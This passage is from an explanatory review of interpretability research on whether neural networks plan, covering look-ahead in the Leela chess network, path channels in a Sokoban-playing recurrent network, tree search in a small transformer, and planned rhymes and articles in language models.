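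The fifth move followed the same order. Patching its square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where moves three to five repeat the "112" pattern, and almost none in 11233 puzzles, where they repeat "122". In 11223 puzzles, L12H12 also carries information from the fifth move's square to the first move's. For the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, Cruz used a separate set of 2,200 puzzles. The patching effects were small, and a probe for the square did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network, so the seventh move is probably about the limit of the network's look-ahead.

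A mechanism that works the same way at several depths is hard to explain as a separate stored pattern for each combination. But the regularity has exceptions, such as 12334 puzzles, where L12H12 mainly carries information from the third move instead of the fifth, contrary to Cruz's rule.

Other results count against a unified planner. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without checkmate. When all three moves land on the same square, two heads in layer 11 respond most strongly, and in puzzles labelled 122 or 123 no single head stands out. The heads specialise by surface features of the line, such as whether two moves share a square. A planner could also have specialised parts, but these features make no difference to the logic of looking ahead.

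Planning, as most people understand it, also involves comparing lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and each move led to a predictable reply and follow-up. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines.

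The result shows that both follow-ups affect the output, but not that the network compares them. Because probabilities add up to 1, when two moves share almost all of the probability, lowering the score of one by 0.5 raises the log odds of the other by about 0.5, even if the network processed the two lines separately. L12H12 did seem to handle them independently. Two stored patterns, each with its own follow-up square, would affect each other's probabilities in the same way.

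Cruz also wanted positions where two different sacrifices both force mate on the next move. The Lichess collection of four million puzzles seemed to contain none, so Cruz composed some by hand. Even in fairly simple ones, Leela sometimes chose neither mate. In one position where it missed both, L12H12's links were weak but still mainly between squares involved in the two mates. A few handmade examples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the look-ahead machinery can operate in an arrangement that was probably new to the network, without determining the move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

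### Right moves that the last layer discards

Sandmann and colleagues found the same separation between look-ahead and the final choice in thousands of ordinary puzzles. They used a version of the *logit lens*, a method that leaves out what the later layers would add and applies the network's final scoring step to an earlier state. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer. Leela's Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, was 993 after layer 5, 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 with all its layers.

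One of their solved puzzles has nearly the same combination as the g6 sacrifice, but for Black: a knight goes to g3, a pawn takes it and a rook mates on h6. Queen moves score highest before the first layer, and captures do in the early layers. The knight sacrifice leads after layer 6 with 27%. It then falls behind a queen check that loses the queen, and later behind an immediate rook move to h6, which has 52% after layer 12. The sacrifice finishes with 88%. Most of the moves that temporarily outrank it seem to follow rules of thumb (move the queen, take something, give check), and all of them lose.

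Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if the correct move is ranked first after some earlier layer but not in the final output. They collected 8,648 of these, using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to find the player's later moves once the earlier ones had been played, to ensure that it could play out the line.

A layer can produce the right move without any look-ahead. About 78% of the solutions start with a capture, and early layers tend to give captures high probability anyway. In one forgotten puzzle, the winning queen capture already had a probability of 63% after the first layer, probably just because it was an attractive capture. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns, though the interventions had somewhat smaller effects. They counted look-ahead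 as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares, which was true of 85.9% of the puzzles suited to the test.

They also tested whether the right move depended on this information. In 2,068 puzzles, look-ahead was present by that measure and the network still ranked the right move first after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single link in L12H12 displaced the right move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 5.8% for cutting the head's strongest other link. Cutting both the L12H12 link and the corresponding link in L13H3, a head that partly backs up L12H12, raised the figure to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds on how often the right move depended on the information, because the information can travel by other routes. But some of the remaining right moves may have come from heuristics that happened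 to favour them.

The table compares the forgotten puzzles with a set of solved ones.

| Measure | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Median probability of the right move after layer 13 | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Median probability of the right move in the final output | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Average share of search visits to the right move | 95.3% | 93.1% |

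The last row shows whether the search that Leela was trained to imitate would also have rejected these moves. If so, Leela might have been right to reject them. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on every puzzle and found that it strongly favours the right move in both sets. Rejecting these moves is therefore an error by the standard of Leela's own training, although Leela probably never encountered these positions there.

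### A preference for safe play

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move is still ahead after the last layer's attention heads, but the final block of neurons then lowers its rank. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was a learned preference for safety.

To measure which moves different layers favoured, the researchers applied formulas for king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, to 10,000 positions from computer games. The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

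They then steered the network against this preference. They calculated the direction in the running state that reduces the influence of the opponent's threats on Leela's moves, and added it at all 64 squares after layer 13. They chose the steering strength using a general set of 10,000 puzzles. On this set, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles outside this set. Adding random directions had much less effect.

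Part of this gain may have nothing to do with look-ahead. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so a network that plays more aggressively would solve more of them without calculating ahead. In the general set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it. The 71.7% therefore can't be read as the share of puzzles in which the network had already calculated the solution but failed to play it.

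A further experiment does support the idea that steering removes an obstacle. Sandmann and colleagues steered the network towards attack much earlier, after layer 2. In the puzzles that the network solved only with this steering, they tracked the probability of the right move through the remaining layers. It hardly changed in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in log odds came in the last layer. If steering had worked by making the network find better attacks, the improvement should have appeared in earlier layers.

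As one would expect of a heuristic, the last layer's preference usually helps but does harm when a sound sacrifice looks like a piece given up for nothing. Without the last layer, Leela would choose the right move in only 76.7% of the solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but they ran their interventions on only one network. They have not identified which neurons apply the preference or exactly what activates them.

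### Look-ahead as one contribution among several

Leela seems to work much like the toy planning network, in which the mate counted in favor of the sacrifice and the loss of the knight counted against it, but with many more contributions, whose sizes vary by position. In the solved puzzles, look-ahead is often the reason the right move ranks first. In the forgotten puzzles, look-ahead usually contributes too, but the preference for safety outweighs it. In most of the original 900,000 puzzles, a network with 390,000 weights assigned a fair probability to at least one of the solver's moves, so look-ahead may add little there.

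Neither explanation, in its pure form, fits all of these results. If Leela only associated the current board with the current move, cutting the links that represent what a rook could do from h4 should not matter so much more than cutting other links. But Leela should not find a forced mate in layer 13 and drop it in layer 14 if a unified planner chose its moves. The forgotten puzzles also make it harder to infer mechanisms from errors. When Leela misses a mate in two, it often has the information it needs but a competing rule overrides it, so the miss alone doesn't show that the network can't calculate.

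It is unknown how much of Leela's play comes from look-ahead and how much from simple heuristics. Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose unusually complex positions, and they say that measuring the role of look-ahead in ordinary play would require a better understanding of how it combines with heuristics. It is also unclear how Leela produces the look-ahead information. Its layers may simulate the capture and the rook move. Alternatively, a learned pattern may pick out h4 as a promising square, and more general machinery may then check what a rook could do there and pass the result to g6. This second process would also be a mixture, using heuristics to propose the continuation and reusable knowledge of the pieces to test it.

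## Planning traced through the weights of Sokoban networks

The chess experiments don't show how Leela produces its information about later moves. Researchers understand this process better in a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. They began with probes and interventions, as in chess, and then worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights.

### Irreversible pushes and a network that repeats itself

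In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, if that square is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and the level becomes unsolvable if that corner isn't a target. A push can also cause a problem later, if the box blocks a corridor that another box must pass through. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every large level quickly.

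The network is a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has only 1.29 million weights. Before each move, it runs through the same three layers three times, and it keeps an internal memory from one move to the next. Each layer holds 32 *channels*, which are maps of the board with one number per square. The network updates these maps with *kernels*, 3×3 grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values of that square and its eight neighbours. Each kernel applies the same weights at every square.

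The DRC learned by trial and error from rewards, whereas Leela learned to reproduce the results of a search program. The DRC received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, and −0.1 for every move. The training levels had four boxes and an 8×8 playing area.

### A plan fifty moves ahead

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a DRC for two billion moves, after which it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set. They trained a linear probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it, if one ever did. The probe correctly predicted at least 90% of pushes fifty moves in advance.

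The researchers also edited the network's activity just enough to make the probe give a different direction, and the network's moves often changed to match. Edits based on a similar probe for the player's own path had much less effect. The network therefore stores and uses a plan, in the sense of a sequence of future actions.

Finding a plan in a network doesn't show how the network made it. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without memory or repetition. It played worse, but a probe could read a similar plan from its activity. They distinguish having a plan from *search*, in which a system considers many plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the best. Their probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan but very little evidence of search. The researchers found no sign of several plans held at once, or of values the network could use to choose between them.

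### Walking in circles to gain time

The network's use of extra time is better evidence that it computes its plans step by step. When the researchers made the player stand still for six moves at the start, the network solved an additional 4.7% of levels. The benefit was greatest for levels with long solutions. In the levels it solved only with the extra time, the network without that time put its first box on a target about four moves too early, which earned a quick reward but left the level unsolved.

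The network also gains time on its own by sometimes moving the player in a loop back to the same square without touching a box, even though each move lowers the score by 0.1 points. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), an account of the project for general readers, describes a level where the player first paces around but takes a more direct route when the network is given time at the start.

Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these loops and tested whether they served to give the network more time to compute. Most began within the first five moves, and making the network wait for six moves at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of waiting moves, the network then followed the same route for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They also trained networks that were penalized less for waiting than for walking.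 These networks replaced many of the loops with waiting, while the total number of moves spent looping or waiting stayed roughly constant.

The plan was worse than usual when a loop began. The probe's F1 score for future pushes was 51% then, compared with 68% at similar times outside loops, and it rose faster during the loop. All this fits an unfinished search, but it also fits a chain of heuristics that needs several rounds to produce its result, which the researchers say they can't rule out.

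### Diverting a box onto a longer route

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied another DRC with the same three-by-three design. They counted a network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The probes predicted what would happen at a square from the network's activity at that square alone. Adding the activity of the eight neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores each planned push at the square where it will happen. Probes that received only the raw board did far worse, so the probes that read the network's activity weren't solving the levels themselves.

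For the main intervention, the researchers built levels in which three boxes stood next to targets and the fourth could take a short or a long route. The network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "no box will leave this square" at squares along the short route, and its vector for the first push of the long route at the box's square. With these edits in the last layer, the network solved 80.6% of the levels by the long route, compared with 4.1% for random vectors of similar size. The effect was much less clear in the first layer (56.2% against 31.5%). In similar levels with two routes for the player, last-layer edits succeeded 98.8% of the time, against 27.8% for random vectors.

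The edits specified only the first push of the long route, and the network produced the remaining pushes, around the walls and onto the target. A bag of associations between boards and moves could do this only if it also covered the positions along a route that the network normally avoids.

Bush and colleagues also watched the probes' predictions change while the network computed. The predicted routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once, which resembled the classical method of bidirectional search. Sometimes the network replaced a route that ran into an obstacle with a longer one, or assigned a box to a different target. These examples are the main evidence that the network evaluates its plans, but they are weaker evidence than the interventions, because a route could also change when a slower heuristic overrides a faster one.

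### Path channels and the kernels between them

The weights show what makes the routes grow. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the DRC from the 2024 study channel by channel in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026). An earlier version was titled *Interpreting learned search* (2025).

Of the network's 96 channels, 59 are *path channels*, which store future moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the network will push a box right from that square. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves ten to fifty steps away. This lets the network plan two different pushes for one square. The later push is stored in a long-term channel and moves to a short-term one after the earlier push happens.

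The network builds a route in these channels as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board place the first values near boxes and targets.
2. *Extension kernels* copy a value from one square to the next. If a box will get pushed right from one square, it will arrive at the square to the right, so the "box right" value spreads there. Other kernels work backwards from the target, to squares from which a push would lead onto the route. Turns have their own kernels with smaller weights, so routes mostly turn only where they can't continue straight.
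3. Walls, targets and other boxes add negative values that stop the extension.
4. The extension kernels also spread negative values. When a route reaches a dead end, the negative value there travels back along the route and weakens it.
5. Where several directions compete at a square, each short-term channel inhibits the others until only the strongest remains. The researchers call this *winner-takes-all*.

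Other channels then copy the box's route to the squares where the player must stand, extend a path from the player to the box, and select the next move.

### A small level by hand

The following level has a wall around it, one box and one target.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **2** | floor | box | floor | floor |
| **3** | floor | floor | wall | wall |
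| **4** | floor | floor | floor | target |

The target is two squares to the right of the box and two squares down. The solution is to push the box down twice, walk around to A4 and push it right twice. Pushing right first looks just as good because the distances are equal, but two pushes to the right would put the box on D2, with walls to its right and below. The player could then never move it again, because pushing it left or up would mean standing inside a wall.

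In a simplified version of the network's procedure, each value spreads by one square per round. The table follows only the branches that matter.

| Round | Route right from the box | Route down from the box | Route back from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "right" at B2 | "down" at B2 | "right" at C4 |
| 2 | "right" at C2 | "down" at B3 | "right" at B4 |
| 3 | "right" at D2 | target's support reaches B3 | joined to the box's route |
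| 4 | stopped by the wall | target's support reaches B2 | |
| 5–7 | negative value spreads to D2, C2 and B2 | | |

After round 2, the two partial routes meet. A push down from B3 takes the box to B4, where "right" is already active, so the channels now contain all four pushes. Suppose that "right" and "down" both started with a value of 0.6 at B2. The connection to the target adds 0.3 to "down", and the dead end subtracts 0.5 from "right", leaving "down" at 0.9 and "right" at 0.1. If the network then subtracts each direction's value from the other's, "down" has 0.8 and "right" has −0.8, so the network pushes the box down.

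In this example, the network detects that D2 is a trap by extending a route there and failing to extend it further. No kernel stores that fact, and the same kernels would detect traps the same way if the walls were arranged differently.

### Breaking and repairing the mechanism

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these steps by intervening on the network. When they erased what the path channels had accumulated over earlier moves, keeping only what the network could compute afresh from the previous board, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, while doing it to the 37 non-path channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The network therefore stores its plan mostly, though not entirely, in the path channels.

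One test of the winner-takes-all mechanism used a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and one starting right. Normally one route soon suppresses the other. With the kernels between the two directions set to zero, both routes stayed active.

To test how the network prunes dead ends, the researchers used a level where the route back from the target runs into a wall before the network finds another way. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the failed route and extended it through the wall. They then searched 512 levels for similar cases, in which part of a route had faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels but only 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers point out that negative values have other functions in the short-term channels, such as winner-takes-all,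 so the pruning account is better supported for distant moves than for immediate ones.

In a 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the DRC on levels larger than its training boards. Its final stage accepts only boards of the training size, but its kernels can run on a board of any size, so the researchers replaced the final stage with a simple probe for the next move. Without further training, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than the training boards in both dimensions. It solved only 221 of 486 levels from the same collections that fit within the training size, so many of the failures had little to do with size. But size alone did cause failures in a simple zigzag corridor, where the network solved every version up to 15×15 squares and failed at 16×16 and above, however many steps it ran.

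The weight-level study traced this limit to the values in the path channels, which get weaker as a route grows and after 10 to 15 squares are too weak to extend it. Multiplying the kernels that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the dead-end level that the unmodified network could not solve. This is good evidence for the account, which led to a specific repair that worked on boards sixteen times the area of the training boards. With a larger factor on the 40×40 level, the route got stuck in a loop and the other values became chaotic.

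### What is left for the heuristic explanation

On its own, an extension kernel fits the definition of a heuristic. It responds only to an active adjacent square and continues the route in the same direction, even if the next square is a wall. Other kernels have to correct that error.

But each round starts from the result of the last, so a few local rules can build a route of dozens of pushes that no single rule contains. This means the kernels don't work as a bag of separate heuristics. The rules also encode what a push does to a box. The network therefore plans, in the sense used for the chess network.

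This generality comes partly from the design. A DRC has to apply the same kernel to every square, so training could not have produced a separate rule for each location, as it did in Othello-GPT. The design does not force the kernels for the four directions to match, but training still produced similar extension kernels for all four, and did so again in four more networks that started from different random weights.

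The earlier FAR AI research note *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network that seems to find paths by repeating a local rule. The network was trained on 9×9 mazes but also ran on a 33×33 one. Judging by its output after each round, it gives dead ends a negative value and the start and goal a positive one, then spreads these values along the corridors. A value passes through a junction only once all but one of the branches have a value. The squares that are still positive at the end form the path. The evidence for this comes from pictures of a single maze, so it is much weaker than the evidence for Sokoban.

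The DRC's procedure also differs from a textbook search. It never represents the whole board as it would look after a push, it deals with each box separately, and it doesn't compare the lengths of finished routes. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its last stretch was straight and arrived with a higher value. When the longer route was three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they connect first.

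### What the weights have not explained

The account is most complete for moving one box to one target. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain what determines when the network switches between boxes, although much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from how boxes interact. In one level from the 2024 study, the player tries indefinitely to put two boxes on the same target, possibly because the network plans for each box separately.

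The researchers call another 21 channels heuristics, though they don't know what these channels respond to. Some of them matter on difficult levels. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle also sometimes makes the network choose a different route without improving the solution. Ordinary, context-specific heuristics may therefore influence which routes the network prefers, while the extension kernels build the routes.

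### Searching a tree with six layers

A DRC can repeat its layers for as long as the player waits, but a transformer such as Othello-GPT has a fixed depth. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied what a six-layer transformer does when a problem needs more steps than the model has layers.

The task is to find a path through a tree of 16 numbered nodes, where each node has at most two children. The prompt lists the connections, then a goal at the end of one branch, then the starting point at the root. The transformer has to output the path node by node, and even the correct first step depends on which branch leads to the goal. It output the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

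The transformer works backwards from the goal. Suppose the path is 1, 7, 3, 12. The first layer stores each node's parent alongside the node. The second layer looks up the parent of 12 and finds 3, the third finds 7, and the fourth finds 1, which is the current position, so the next step is 7. With six layers, the transformer can trace back at most five connections this way.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested whether an attention head passes on only the identity of the node at a given height above the goal. They replaced the head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the same height. If the head passes on nothing else, the swap should not reduce performance. The transformer kept almost all of its performance on paths of up to five connections. This directly tests causal abstraction, because the proposed algorithm determines which pairs of trees should be interchangeable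 at each layer.

For longer paths, the transformer also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at tokens whose own content it no longer needs, and joins them to the path from the goal. Patching those tokens had no effect on paths of up to four connections and little effect at five, but clearly impaired performance on longer paths.

The other method is a rule in the last two layers that raises the scores of the current node's children if they have children of their own. It doesn't check whether the goal lies below them. If the goal is far away and only one child has children, the rule must be right. Otherwise it is a guess, though often a good one, because long paths tend to occur in trees with few branches. The same network contains both an exact backward search and a heuristic that contributes when the path is too long for the search to finish in the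 available layers. The analysis covers only prompts that list the connections from the bottom of the tree upwards, and a language model trained on ordinary text may solve such problems differently.

The depth limit can be sharp, as experiments on a related task show. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025), a three-layer transformer had to follow a chain of facts for a fixed number of steps. Its accuracy was perfect at three steps but fell to 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five. The paper's analysis predicts that a three-layer transformer can follow four steps only when the facts appear in a favourable order.

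Writing out the intermediate steps removes much of this limit. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way, including trees outside its training data. The written text carries the result of one round into the next, as the DRC's memory does.

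## Intervention studies of planned words in language models

A language model writes a line of verse one token at a time and cannot revise it, so the early words of the line limit which rhymes can sensibly end it. The model could choose the rhyming word first and write towards it, or write any plausible line and look for a rhyme near the end. Several research groups have tried to find out which it does by changing a model's internal activity between the two lines of a couplet. One group reports planning in all 23 models it tested, but another finds that only one of 14 models uses a rhyme stored at the line break.

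### Rabbit or habit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using the method that revealed Haiku's two addition paths, they traced an important part of the influence on "rabbit" to the line break, before the second line began. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and these later helped raise the score of "rabbit". The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the sound and the subject together raising the score of "rabbit" at the last moment.

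Interventions on the model supported this account. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to write about "a powerful habit" instead. To check which token position mattered, they suppressed the features for both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.

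The words leading up to the end of the line also depended on these features. In the circuit that produced the word "like", the "rabbit" features at the line break activated features that normally come before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model replace the comparison with wording that suited "habit". Adding the "rabbit" and "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems made the model end its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

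The 70% figure counts only the last word, not whether the rest of the line leads up to it, and the published examples differ on this. After a first line about moonlight, the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", where the meadow makes "green" a natural ending. After a first line about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing in the line leads up to "green". One of the lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

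Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed the features in the others, or the model may not always choose the word early. The experiment with 25 poems can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers supplied the words themselves.

### Two associations in a row

The heuristic explanation needs only two learned links for the rabbit couplet. One leads from a rhyme and a subject to a word, so a line about a carrot ending in "grab it" activates "rabbit". The other leads from that word to a phrase that often comes before it, such as "like a". The model would then write "like a" because of a word that comes later, without computing which phrases would lead to that word.

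The interventions rule out some simpler explanations of this couplet. Changing the features at the line break changed the line, so the model was using those features and did not leave the choice of rhyme to the last token. It could also write sensible lines towards "green" after first lines that don't rhyme with it, so it doesn't depend on stored pairs of lines. These results meet the standard for look-ahead used in the chess experiments, so Haiku looks ahead in that sense.

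It is still unclear how the model gets from "rabbit" to "like". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as reasoning backwards from the planned word. A planner would select the comparison because it gives "rabbit" a grammatical place at the end of the line, whereas an association would produce it because the two often occur together in text. Suppressing "rabbit" would remove the comparison in both cases. The experiments also don't show whether the model compares possible lines ending in "rabbit" and "habit", although both candidates are active. Nobody has traced the steps from the line break to the end of a verse the way researchers traced routes in the Sokoban network.

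*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) likewise distinguishes between the presence, construction and use of information about the future. The rabbit experiments are good evidence that this information is present and used, but they reveal little about how it is constructed.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen set two requirements for planning, drawing on the rabbit study, which Ameisen had also worked on. The first, *forward planning*, is that a representation of a coming word causes the model to produce that word. The second, *backward planning*, is that the representation also shapes the text leading up to the word. Their example of forward planning alone is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A representation of "Austin" might already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to produce "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so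 the representation does not shape the text leading up to "Austin".

The researchers also tested whether predicting a future word from a model's activity is enough to show planning, as some earlier work had assumed. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. A probe could often predict which of four common animals the model would name from the activity at the last token of the prompt, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers then replaced that token's activity in every layer with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Each model they tested switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept the original one. The probe may have detected something about the story that makes one animal likelier than another, while the model selects the animal only when it reaches that word. There was also little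 sign of backward planning, because the text before the animal was generic, as in "a small, curious fox".

Sion describes a related problem in experiments on the options a model does not choose. A probe that can identify the chosen option may also be able to identify the rejected one by elimination, even if the model never represented it.

### "An accountant" in five sizes of model

The choice between "a" and "an" is a simple test of both conditions. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen made 458 such descriptions of professions and objects, 353 that call for "a" and 105 that call for "an". They gave these to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights.

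All five models chose "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, chose "a" even in every case that needed "an". The 4B and 8B models did progressively better on "an", but only the 14B model got more than 80% of those cases right. Given the correct article, the models generally went on to produce the intended noun more than 60% of the time, so the smaller models did not fail simply because they didn't know the words.

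In the 14B model, features for accounting activate features that raise the score of "accountant", which activate features that raise the score of "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activity by five corrected many wrong choices of "a". Strengthening the same number of random features did not help. Strengthening the planned-word features also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Hanna and Ameisen therefore describe the mechanism in these models as nascent.

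None of these changes had much effect where "a" was correct. Since "a" is much more common, the models seem to treat it as the default and need information about the coming word mainly to override it. The task thus involves both a crude heuristic that is usually right and look-ahead that corrects it.

The result might have a simpler explanation, that the vector the "accountant" feature adds to the running state happens to point partly towards "an". If something else in the model raised the scores of both articles, this small direct effect would be enough to choose between them. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the planning features while holding all other features at their original values, which blocks any effect that passes through later features. With the other features fixed, setting the planning features to zero did less harm, and strengthening them made the choice of article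 worse as often as better. The planning features' influence therefore depends largely on intermediate features.

This test rules out a one-step association as the whole explanation, but the heuristic reading predicts a chain of associations. When the researchers strengthened the planning features in ordinary stories, the models often produced the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" in front of it. The link between the "accountant" feature and "an" therefore depends on context.

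### Is "an accountant" one stored unit?

The model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word and begin with "an" without planning, just as it begins any word with its first piece. Hanna and Ameisen address this objection with a second task, in which a model should continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The model has to calculate the number, and "is 1 dog" is unlikely to be stored as a unit. Models with at least 8 billion weights always chose "is" correctly, while the 4B model scored just below chance. The smaller models could do the subtraction, but sometimes wrote that there "are 1 dog". Here too, changing the features for the coming number changed the verb.

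The reply counts against stored phrases, but a rule that links the result "1" to "is" remains possible. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) also reports mixed results from a similar experiment. The researchers asked Gemma3 27B questions whose answer was 1 or 3, such as how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and steered the model at the question mark. Steering from 1 towards 3 changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of cases but never changed the number. Steering from 3 towards 1 changed the verb to "is" in 9.4% of cases and changed the number in 9.0%. When the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered 1, so steering towards 1 must sometimes have changed a representation of the number as well. Steering towards 3 seems to have changed only the grammar.

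In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, Kim and Lee (2026) studied how three models with 1 to 3 billion weights choose between "a" and "an". In each model, a single direction in the token vectors separates words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound. It correctly classifies nearly all the words whose first letter is misleading, such as "hour" and "university". Kim and Lee then made up tokens with random but realistic vectors, placed them in a Chinese sentence for translation and had the model continue the English text "I saw". As they moved a made-up token along the direction from consonant to vowel, the model's preference shifted from "a" to "an". The models could not have stored phrases containing tokens they had never encountered, so they apply a general rule about sounds.

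In this test, the noun was already in the prompt, so Kim and Lee also tested ordinary Wikipedia text, where the model has to anticipate the noun. They used the activity just before the article to predict the word after it, and the right word was among the top five guesses about 90% of the time. Changing the vowel-or-consonant part of this forecast flipped the article in 84 to 90% of cases at the most effective layers. That figure may overstate how much the model relies on a forecast. If the article will be "an", the next word will probably start with a vowel, so the method may have partly detected and reversed the choice of article itself. Kim and Lee acknowledge that they have not identified the exact computation.

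Kim and Lee's result seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that small Qwen3 models always output "a". But Kim and Lee kept only examples where the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly, whereas Hanna and Ameisen scored every description. Small models can apparently use the sound of the next word when the text makes that word obvious, but not when they have to infer it from a definition.

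### Couplets in smaller models

The article tasks require looking only one word past the next. To test a longer distance, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen3 models complete 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The 14B model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. The circuits of the larger models show little sign of a target rhyme at the start of the second line. Partway through the line, features for being near the end of a line of verse become active and make the models attend back to the end of the first line. There the models pick up features for the rhyming sound, which then raise the scores of words with that sound.

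To test forward planning, the researchers weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a fair result for models that often fail to rhyme.

The researchers then tested for backward planning by removing the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, and having the steered model supply it. If the steered line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original line, but it did so about equally often after both. In the larger models, steering had changed the middle of the line more than random variation does, but the new words did not make the model noticeably more likely to produce the new rhyme.

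Some results suggested planning over shorter stretches. In some of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for a specific word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced whole phrases, like "had a recurring dream". But only about 10% of the 14B model's outputs contained the chosen word, stayed coherent and adapted the text before the word. A model could also have stored "in the night" as a single phrase, so the objection about "an accountant" is stronger here.

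Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab", while the features that raised the score of "habit" mattered only at the last token. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku to improvise in this way. The result also fits the bag-of-heuristics explanation well, because separate cues for sound and meaning combine to produce the word.

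The same study found planning in Gemma-2-2B when the model wrote code, so the criteria are not too strict to detect planning in that model. In a task that required sorting pairs by their second element, a feature for the index "1" was active several tokens early. Suppressing it made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule. Haiku's couplet would also have met the criteria at the word "like", where suppressing "rabbit" changed the next word, the words after it and the rhyme. The contrast between Haiku and Gemma-2-2B therefore comes more from the models, or the tools for finding features in them, than from the definition of planning.

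### Where the rhyme is stored

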